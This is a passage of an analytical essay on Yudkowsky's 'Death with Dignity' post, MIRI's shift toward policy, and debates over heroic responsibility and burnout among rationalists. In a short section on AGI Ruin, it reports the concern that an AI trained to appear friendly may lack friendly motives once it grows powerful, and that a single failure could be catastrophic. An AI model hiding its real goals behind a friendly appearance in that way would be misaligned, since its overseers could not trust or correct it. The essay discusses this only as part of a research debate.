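A project that moves the odds from 1:1024 to 1:512 therefore earns as much dignity as one that moves them from 1:1 to 2:1, although the second adds about 170 times as much to the chance of survival. This makes sense if different people's work adds up. Ten projects worth one bit each would raise the chance from 0.10 per cent to 50 per cent, even though the first few would seem to achieve nothing. Yudkowsky accepted that with enough dignity humanity would survive, but he told his readers not to get their hopes up.

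One commenter showed that maximising log odds is a poor ultimate goal. Suppose one plan gives a 0.5 per cent chance of survival, and another is equally likely to give 0.1 per cent or 1 per cent. The second plan is better, because its average chance is 0.55 per cent. But its average log odds correspond to a chance of only about 0.32 per cent, so someone who maximises log odds will choose the first. Such a person may even avoid finding out how bad things are. Yudkowsky replied that in the long term one should maximise the absolute chance of survival, and that dignity is a short-term guide for people whose chance of survival is still very low. He compared it to a gambler staking only part of his money because he expects more chances to bet later.

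Much of the post warns against convenient assumptions. A person with a clever scheme may reason that everyone will die if it fails, so they might as well assume it will work. Yudkowsky answered that people don't stop at one assumption. If each has, say, a 10 per cent chance of being true, someone who makes three is planning for a world that has a one in a thousand chance of being real. He expected any survivors to be people who had kept a realistic picture of their situation, and so were ready when part of that picture proved too pessimistic. He also rejected desperate unethical acts, because he thought they would not save the world and would destroy the trust people would need if a real chance appeared.

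He also proposed discounting optimistic estimates heavily in untested fields. He would treat a plan that seemed 40 per cent likely to work as having no chance, and would give a plan that seemed certain to work perhaps a 50 per cent chance. He offered no track record to support these figures.

### Arguments over the framing

Many readers were unsure whether Yudkowsky meant the post, because of its date and a closing exchange in which he half agrees that it is an April Fool's joke. Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, replied in a comment endorsed by Yudkowsky and Soares that the title and the closing exchange were jokes and the rest was sincere. He said that MIRI had not given up on reducing the risk, and that not everyone there shared Yudkowsky's outlook. In his survey of the staff a year earlier, the five who replied put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI at 66, 70, 70, 96 and 98 per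 cent. He also said he would be shocked if Yudkowsky thought the chance of success was as low as one in a billion.

A commenter called AI_WAIFU rejected the whole framing with an expletive, writing that whatever the odds, adopting dignity as a goal was emotionally "tantamount to giving up". AI_WAIFU expected to fight much less hard for dignity, and suspected that other people would too. This is an objection to the proposed attitude, so it would stand even if Yudkowsky's forecast were right. Bensinger thought that both attitudes had dangers, that Yudkowsky was guarding against losing touch with reality and AI_WAIFU against losing motivation, and that people should use whichever attitude worked for them.

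Another commenter defended Yudkowsky by imagining a man who decides early in life to build a time machine because it would be immensely valuable. As evidence grows that he will fail, he still thinks the stakes are too high to give up. In the commenter's view, he would do better to accept the evidence and perhaps invent a flying car instead.

Jeffrey Ladish kept Yudkowsky's strategy but wanted a different name for it. In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022), he borrowed a term from the card game *Magic: The Gathering*, in which an "out" is a card or a piece of luck that would still let a losing player win. A good player who is far behind identifies these outs and plans for one to arrive. Ladish found "playing to your outs" more motivating because people usually say "dying with dignity" about terminally ill patients who have accepted death.

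Several readers objected that a *Magic* player knows which cards are in the deck, while nobody knows all the ways humanity might survive. A person who thinks they have found the only out may take terrible risks for it and ruin other outs they never noticed. Ladish said that he didn't currently know of any outs and that the first task was to look for them. The objection seems right, because a player who knows of no outs can't play to them, and the advice then amounts to learning more about the situation.

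Ladish's worry about motivation still has some support, because a leading alignment researcher had told him that Yudkowsky's constant predictions of failure had sapped their motivation. But one reader of the 2022 post said they decided to work on alignment after realising that the experts had no solution. These are two anecdotes, and nobody seems to have measured which reaction is more common.

### Does the 2022 post contradict the 2008 essays?

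On LessWrong, *MIRI's Death with Dignity but in 80 seconds* compared the move from survival to dignity with *Trying to Try*, where Yudkowsky had objected in 2008 to goals that people can meet by feeling that they have done enough. Dignity has an outside standard, since people earn it only by improving the real chance of survival, but nobody can measure a change in that chance from 0.10 to 0.19 per cent. One defender of the post said that people can sense which of two plans is more dignified even when both seem to leave the chance at zero, but if so, they are again judging their own efforts by feel.

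Yudkowsky also gave himself credit in a way that the 2008 essays discourage. He wrote that he had burned himself out to some degree when survival seemed about 50 per cent likely, that he had "earned a lot of dignity already", and that he could now try a little less hard. His reason was that effort matters most when the chance of survival is near 50 per cent, because the same effort then raises it the most. This is true if effort is judged by the absolute chance of survival, but one bit of dignity counts the same however likely survival is.

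Yudkowsky's 2008 and 2022 positions differ most on expecting to fail. In 2008 he warned that people who believe at heart that they will fail won't hold themselves to a high enough standard. By 2022 he believed that he would fail, and he asked others to face the same forecast. If his 2008 warning was right, AI_WAIFU had good reason to worry.

Michael Bratman's account of intention supports a defence of Yudkowsky. If it is irrational to intend what you believe you won't do, then someone who accepts the 2022 forecast cannot rationally intend to save the world. They can still intend to improve the odds, which is the goal Yudkowsky proposed.

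He also stopped refusing to state a probability, though his figure of "0%" was not a precise estimate. He had more evidence by then, since MIRI had tried and abandoned its main research programme. His view of false solutions barely changed. In 2008 he had warned against seizing on a bad idea to escape the tension of an unsolved problem, and the convenient assumptions of 2022 are the same mistake.

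### Impossible, or too late?

In June 2022 Yudkowsky gave his reasons for pessimism in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*. He set a low bar for success, saying he would accept a powerful AI that carried out some decisive task with less than a 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people.

He also said that none of his points was about impossibility in principle. If people had a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing the simple ideas that work in practice, he thought they could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. His example of a simple idea came from neural networks, which became easier to train when researchers replaced the sigmoid function with a simpler one, the ReLU. Researchers found such improvements by trial and error, but Yudkowsky thought that a serious mistake with a sufficiently powerful AI would kill everyone, leaving nobody to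 try again. He did not claim that the problem would be beyond human scientists if they had a century and unlimited retries.

Christiano replied later that month, in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He agreed that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but thought they could learn from experiments and failures before it. If weaker systems fail in the same ways as stronger ones, researchers can have many of the retries that Yudkowsky thought they lacked. Yudkowsky expected stronger systems to fail in new ways. He had written in April that training an AI to appear friendly would not give it friendly motives that persisted once its abilities reached far beyond its training.

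### From solving alignment to stopping AI

In a March 2023 article in *TIME*, Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs. He said in an interview soon afterwards that he had assumed the idea had no popular support, but that it seemed undignified not to say what ought to be done. The response surprised MIRI. The article was the magazine's most visited page for a week, and at a US Senate forum that year, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer asked attendees to estimate the chance of doom.

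In January 2024 MIRI announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. It wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI or, failing that, to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop dangerous projects later. MIRI thought these efforts were very unlikely to save humanity but knew of no plan with better odds.

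Calling for a worldwide halt reversed an important part of Yudkowsky's 2008 plan. He had valued a small project because it did not require most people to do anything unusual, but a halt requires the major governments to cooperate.

MIRI added that Yudkowsky and Soares thought humanity should first enhance human intelligence and leave alignment to the smarter people who resulted. Yudkowsky has summed up his message as "back off and augment". He had been thinking about human enhancement since at least December 2002, when he offered his thoughts on the subject to anyone who would spend at least $100 million a year on enhancement.

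One commenter thought MIRI was giving up on research too soon, and estimated that only ten to twenty people had attempted original lines of attack, many of whom shared the same assumptions. Physicists had spent decades looking for the ether because they took absolute rest for granted, until Einstein dropped the assumption. This closely resembles Yudkowsky's 2008 argument that a problem can look impossible because people are confused about it. It is a good reason to support researchers with different ideas, though they may not succeed in time.

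MIRI kept to its new course. MIRI (2024) reported in its end-of-year update that it had enough money for about two years. In 2025 it published *The Problem*, an introduction to AI as an extinction threat, and that September Yudkowsky and Soares published a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that engineers grow modern AIs through training without understanding what results, and so cannot choose what an AI will want. The title omits the condition that the builders use something like current techniques and understanding. The book therefore keeps to the position of *AGI Ruin*, that people are not ready to align a superintelligence, and does not claim that nobody ever could.

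The hope in the book's last chapter, "Where There's Life, There's Hope", is political and rests partly on the fact that people have so far avoided nuclear war. In its fundraiser after the book came out, MIRI (2025) said it intended to try things unlike anything it had tried before, which made it hard for outsiders to judge its plans by its past.

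## Heroic responsibility and the criticisms of extraordinary effort

In 2008 Yudkowsky told people to aim at the outcome itself. In a novel three years later, his hero argues that a person must also answer for the outcome, even when the job officially belongs to someone else. The hero calls this heroic responsibility.

The novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* appeared online in instalments between 2010 and 2015. It retells J. K. Rowling's story with a Harry who has grown up with science. In chapter 75, his friend Hermione, who has been fighting school bullies, says the responsible course is to tell Professor McGonagall and let her take care of it. Harry replies that whatever happens, "it's always your fault". He argues that telling McGonagall does not make McGonagall responsible, and that neither following the rules nor trying one's best is an excuse. In his view, Hermione's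 job ends only when the other girls are permanently safe.

LessWrong's reference page *Heroic Responsibility* defines the ideal as getting the job done no matter what, without shifting responsibility for finishing it onto anyone else. The page lists *Trying to Try* and *Shut Up and Do the Impossible!* as related essays. Harry's remark about trying one's best repeats their argument, but his remark about McGonagall adds responsibility for other people's lapses. Suppose a woman wants a switch flipped and asks a colleague to do it, but he forgets. By the standard of the 2008 essays, she has not reached her goal and should keep going. By Harry's standard, she should also have checked on her colleague, and his lapse counts as her failure.

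"Always your fault" is false if taken literally. Suppose ten people see a small fire that any one of them could put out, and nobody does. The Shapley value, from game theory, divides credit or blame by averaging what each person would add across every order in which the group could assemble. It gives each of the ten a tenth of the blame, and they can't all bear the whole of it. Yet each can truthfully think that the building would still be standing if they had acted, and thinking this will help them more at the next fire than knowing their exact share of the blame.

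Yudkowsky seems to mean responsibility in this practical sense. He endorsed the replies in a Reddit discussion of the chapter, and HPMOR Podcast's *(75) Production Notes* (2012) quote one of them, which says that responsibility refers to what you are willing to do about something and fault doesn't really matter. In chapter 90, Harry explains that there is no point in assigning fault to a part of a system you can't change, which he compares to stepping off a cliff and blaming gravity. This is sensible advice for someone looking for improvements, but Harry's first version can also make people feel guilty.

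### How people use the ideal

LessWrong also lists Nate Soares's 2014 essay *On saving the world* under heroic responsibility. In it, Soares explains what convinced him when he was young to try to save the world.

In November 2025 a LessWrong writer explained heroic responsibility to newcomers using the example of a car dealership. A customer has bought a faulty car, and the sales, legal, repair and finance departments pass the complaint around because handling it is nobody's job. The owner has to deal with it, since they will lose the money. It is also the owner's problem if an employee or an outside agency fails to send out advertisements, even though the owner has much less control over the agency.

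Several readers objected that this was ordinary responsibility, because everyone expects an owner to look after the business. They thought the idea became interesting when an intern in the legal department took charge of the complaint. One gave the example of E. D. Morel, a clerk at a British shipping company in the 1890s, who noticed that its ships carried guns and manacles to the Congo and returned with rubber. Investigating this was not his job, but he worked out that people in the Congo were being robbed at gunpoint and campaigned to stop it.

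Another reader asked whether the ideal makes every unsolved problem in the world one person's job, which would be absurd. People reasonably replied that nobody has to take on a given problem, but someone who does should take on every part of it, including the parts other people were supposed to handle. This makes the ideal much less demanding than Harry's speech suggests, and leaves open which problem to choose.

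Some people don't want to be heroes. In *The Importance of Sidekicks* (2015), Miranda Dixon-Luinenburg, a nurse, wrote that she was happiest supporting someone else's project and that the community's focus on heroes had nearly driven her away. She argued that heroes need sidekicks, as Frodo needed Samwise in *The Lord of the Rings*, and that there were too few capable ones. Yudkowsky endorsed her post and apologised.

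### When strain passes for progress

People who can't measure their progress on a hard problem can still feel how tired they are. *Pain is not the unit of Effort* (2020), by the blogger alkjash, argues that many people measure effort by how much they suffer. When he studied mathematics as a child, his mother took signs of fatigue to mean he was doing his best. If he looked cheerful for long, she decided he could work harder and gave him more hours of study. His fellow students later took eight courses when the university recommended five, then competed over who had slept least. As antidotes, he proposed that if something hurts, you are probably doing it wrong, and that if you are not happy, you are not trying your best, because happiness makes people more effective.

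*Stop pressing the Try Harder button*, a post from the same year, criticises the related habit of resolving to try harder next time after a failure but changing nothing else. People who do this should expect to fail again, because whatever caused the first failure is still there.

Some evidence suggests that extra hours eventually add little output. In a 2014 study, the economist John Pencavel examined records of British munitions workers from the First World War and found that people who worked 70 hours a week produced little more than those who worked 56. Research is very different from munitions work, but fatigue seems unlikely to improve it.

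Yudkowsky can accept nearly all of this. He ranked a new direction above intensity, and pain is a good example of the substitute goals he criticized in *Trying to Try*. But he also wrote of desperation and awful tension, so it is easy to see why readers concluded that they ought to feel terrible.

Alkjash's antidotes can also mislead. Pain from a torn muscle is a reason for a runner to stop, but a researcher may feel bad only because she has recognized that an idea failed. If she treats that discomfort as a sign that she is working badly, she may adopt a false solution to relieve it.

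Information sometimes helps more than extra effort. Gwern Branwen's essay *On Really Trying* collects stories of people who solved a hard problem once they believed it had a solution. George Dantzig, a statistics student at Berkeley around 1939, arrived late to a class and copied two problems from the blackboard, thinking they were homework. He solved them, apologised for taking so long, and learned weeks later that they were famous unsolved problems. In the early 1980s, three players of the arcade game *Ms. Pac-Man* had almost given up looking for a safe place to wait in its hardest maze. Then an acquaintance, who mistakenly believed that other players had beaten the maze, told them so. They worked on it for five days straight and found the safe place.

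Branwen attributes such successes to motivation. The players worked hard, but they also had reason to think that more searching would lead to a solution, which is different from wanting to win. Branwen also counts only people who succeeded, not those who were equally sure that a solution existed and never found it. Yudkowsky's readers can't have the players' confidence anyway, because he tells them to work without faith in success and nobody can assure them that alignment is solvable in time.

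### Living in a permanent emergency

People who take heroic responsibility for a large problem have no natural point at which to rest, since some part of it is always unfinished. One LessWrong reader called the idea "immensely toxic" in a friendship with someone who made credible threats of suicide and blamed the reader for not helping enough. By Harry's standard, the friend's blackmail was no excuse for walking away. The reader was able to leave only after deciding that the friend had to fix her own life, and thought that staying had not been helping her either. Others replied that people choose heroic responsibility for themselves, so nobody can impose it on them. That is how they wanted to use the idea, but "no matter what, it's always your fault" offers little protection to someone who has come to believe it.

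Valentine, a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, which ran workshops on reasoning, made a broader argument in *Slack matters more than any outcome* (2022). Slack is room to manoeuvre, such as uncommitted time or money. He argued that when people force an outcome, the other people and the bodily habits involved adapt and push back, so it takes more force to get the same result. For example, someone who drinks coffee to work through tiredness gets used to it and soon needs it just to feel normal. Valentine thought that people trying to force a good outcome from AI were caught in the same pattern. A few weeks earlier, he had written that if someone's body is in emergency mode when their survival doesn't depend on what they do in the next few minutes, they are misperceiving their situation.

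The second point seems right for most work on AI. Adrenaline helps a person jump out of the way of a car, but it is not much use for years of research. But the claim in Valentine's title is too strong. Slack is valuable largely because it lets people notice mistakes and respond to surprises, which matters because it leads to better outcomes. A doctor with an emergency patient, for example, should give up some slack.

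Soares had already written the best reply in his *Replacing Guilt* essays, which he began posting in 2015 and which include *There is no try*. He keeps the ambition to change the world but rejects guilt as a way of sustaining it. In one essay, he compares a person's seriousness to a gauge, a "grim-o-meter", and advises setting it by one's immediate surroundings. Even if the state of the world is terrible, a researcher does not improve it by being grim at every dinner for twenty years.

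Other essays in the series deal with effort and failure. Soares tells students who only want to pass a course to find out what a pass requires and reach it with as little work as possible, saving their effort for goals they care about. He also discusses people who stay up too late and then berate themselves because they think they could have stopped. Soares says that people often have no real choice at two in the morning, when they are too tired to notice what they are doing. He advises them to look for an earlier moment when they could have acted differently, and to experiment with changing that.

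This is compatible with heroic responsibility in the sense of chapter 90, since Soares also looks for the part of the system that a person can change. It answers the complaint about guilt well but is less convincing as a reply to Valentine, because Soares's readers still badly want a result. Valentine thought the problem was fixating on the outcome, since a person who must reach a certain result will treat every warning as an obstacle. Both writers offer only their own experience and observations, and nobody seems to have compared people who followed one approach with people who followed the other.

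### Many small steps

Luke Muehlhauser of MIRI suggested another way to work on seemingly impossible problems in *Hack Away at the Edges* (2011). He thought that people who saw no route to a whole solution could still make small advances, and that enough of these might bring the solution within reach. The Poincaré conjecture is a good example from mathematics. Grigori Perelman worked alone for years and proved it in 2002 and 2003, about a century after Henri Poincaré posed it. But he used Ricci flow, a technique that Richard Hamilton had introduced in 1982 and spent two decades developing.

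Heroic responsibility may draw people away from such work. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to do as much good as possible with limited resources, argued that a hundred people who each solve 1 per cent of a problem will finish it, but if each tries to solve the whole problem and manages 0.01 per cent, 99 per cent of it remains. The critic added that people with this mindset neglect management and maintenance, and leave useful jobs because they can't see how those jobs would solve everything.

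The numbers are invented, so they show only that the critic's worry is coherent. Another forum member answered that people who take too little responsibility probably do far more harm, though this harm is harder to see because it consists of things that never happen. The member had never heard of anyone leaving a useful job because it would not solve everything. The critic and the forum member may both be right, but about different groups. Most rich people could take on more responsibility without any danger of heroics, while someone who already works on AI safety every weekend may need advice to take on less.

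The best reply to Muehlhauser is that some problems don't reward partial work, just as half a bridge carries nobody across a river. If alignment is like this, a hundred people can each finish a sensible piece without anyone noticing that the middle is missing. In 2026, an organiser of an AI safety fellowship in Sydney proposed that the few people able to take responsibility for the whole problem should do so, and that everyone else should choose one thing they can do well and be honest about what it leaves uncovered. This seems better than asking everyone to be a hero, but it relies on those few people judging correctly whether the pieces fit together.

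### Arnold's planning exercises

Small steps also let people learn from each mistake before they take the next step. Yudkowsky thought this would not be possible with the first sufficiently powerful AI. Raymond Arnold, who helps run LessWrong, devised an exercise to see how people plan when they have to get something right the first time, and described the results in *Optimistic Assumptions, Longterm Planning, and "Cope"* (2024).

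Arnold used *Baba Is You*, a puzzle game in which players change the rules of a level by pushing words around. Players normally learn by moving things and seeing what happens. He asked players to look at the level without touching it, write down a complete plan, and estimate the chance that each step would work.

Three junior alignment researchers did the exercise separately. Each decided that the level looked impossible unless some doubtful assumption about the rules was true, gave that assumption about a 70 per cent chance, and planned around it. When a plan failed, the researcher found another assumption and again gave it about 70 per cent, though one of them did lower an estimate to 60 per cent. Each researcher made three plans, and all nine failed.

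Their estimates were clearly too high. If nine independent plans each had a 70 per cent chance of working, all nine would fail only about once in 50,000 times. But these plans were not independent, because they came from three people struggling with the same kind of puzzle. All three adopted convenient assumptions, which is compatible with a true rate among similar researchers of anywhere from about 29 to 100 per cent. Arnold also had no comparison group, so he could not tell whether alignment researchers do this more than other people, or whether the game's difficulty caused it.

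He later ran the exercise with a group that included more experienced and more pessimistic people, who did better. One solved the level on the first attempt, and another failed but had given a suitably low estimate of success. A third made three attempts, giving each about a 50 per cent chance, and was surprised every time by how the plan went wrong. That person came away unsure whether long-term planning was possible.

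The three junior researchers' reasoning was more excusable in a puzzle game than it would be with a real problem. The game's designer guarantees that each level has a solution, so if a level can be solved only under one assumption, that assumption must be true. The researchers went wrong by thinking they had considered every possibility. In alignment, no designer guarantees a solution, and there may be none available in time, so the same reasoning fails even for someone who has considered everything. Yudkowsky warned against this reasoning in 2008 and 2022, and the exercise at least shows that intelligent people in his field can fall into it within an hour or two.

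### Doing harm for a good cause

*Heroic responsibility is morally neutral* (2025), by the LessWrong user Dumbledore's Army, points out that villains take heroic responsibility too. Martin Luther King could have decided that leading a national movement was not the job of one minister in one church, and Osama bin Laden could have decided that leading a global jihad was not his job, but both took on a task that nobody had assigned them. The post advises people to ask whether a goal is right before cheering on someone determined to reach it.

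Good goals don't remove the danger, because people can be wrong about how to achieve them. One LessWrong user blamed heroic responsibility, or something equivalent to it, for the race between AI companies. The user argued that the companies' leaders are forcing a dangerous technology on humanity without its consent, and that each justifies this by saying they are trying to save the world. Heroic responsibility would also seem to have required Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, to fight the board that fired him in 2023 if he thought it was obstructing his mission. Boards and courts exist partly to limit the damage that biased people can do, and an ideal by which rules count as excuses weakens these institutions.

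Another user replied that the heads of these companies mostly want power. People who care about a problem will often turn down money and status that don't help solve it, and keep working on it after it goes out of fashion. That may be a real difference, but outsiders can't easily observe it, and an ambitious person can sincerely mistake one motive for the other. The critic had no evidence that anyone at these companies took the idea from Yudkowsky. But Yudkowsky's own early plan was for a small group to build a world-changing AI that nobody else had agreed to, so he can't easily say that the ideal misleads only other people.

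Small groups can damage their own members as well. In *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, a 2025 essay in the magazine *Asterisk*, Ozy Brennan, a rationalist writer, examined several groups that had gone badly wrong. Prosecutors have charged members of the most notorious group, the Zizians, over several killings. Brennan argued that Yudkowsky's blog essays implicitly promise readers an art of better thinking and a place in the small elite that will shape humanity's future. A confident leader can easily recruit people who arrive hoping for this. Once members believe that the world depends on their group, exhaustion and mistreatment can seem acceptable. Very few rationalists join such groups, and the groups differed a good deal, so the ideal is at most one cause among several.

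Yudkowsky had addressed this danger before he wrote the novel. In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, posted six days after *Shut Up and Do the Impossible!*, he argued that evolution gave people "corrupted hardware", because ancestors who sincerely believed that they should take power for the good of the tribe, and then used it to benefit themselves, left more descendants. He concluded that people should distrust the thought that they must do something terrible for the greater good. His rule is that people should not cheat to seize power for the good of the tribe, even when doing so would benefit the tribe.

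The rule sounds paradoxical, but it follows from ordinary reasoning about evidence. Suppose that breaking a serious moral rule really is for the best in a fraction *r* of situations, and that people always notice when it is. Suppose also that in a fraction *e* of the other situations, their biased minds tell them that it is for the best when it isn't. When someone becomes convinced that they should break the rule, the chance that they are right is

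*r* / (*r* + (1 − *r*)*e*).

Yudkowsky gives no figures, but if *r* is one in a thousand and *e* is one in fifty, the chance is about 5 per cent. A person who always keeps the rule will be wrong on rare occasions, but will avoid about twenty mistakes for each one they make.

In *Ethical Injunctions*, posted the following week, Yudkowsky defined ethical injunctions as rules to follow even when a person has concluded that breaking them is right, because that person's reasoning is less reliable than the rule. Several LessWrong users have since said that heroic responsibility always included these limits, and Yudkowsky kept to them in 2022 when he rejected desperate unethical acts.

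But the moral limits change the ideal. Harry tells Hermione that there are no excuses, yet someone who leaves a problem unsolved because the only remaining plan involves murder has a good excuse. The two positions are consistent if "whatever it takes" means whatever it takes within certain moral limits. Harry's speech in Chapter 75 doesn't include that qualification, and people quote the speech far more often than the essays from October 2008.

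The injunctions also work best against acts that people already recognise as wrong, such as fraud or violence. An engineer who joins an AI company to make it safer breaks no obvious rule, even if the company turns out to be making the world more dangerous. A member of a high-control group may never consider doing anything terrible, but may work until two every morning because the leader says the future depends on it. A job, a home and friends outside the group probably protect such a person more than any rule about ends and means.
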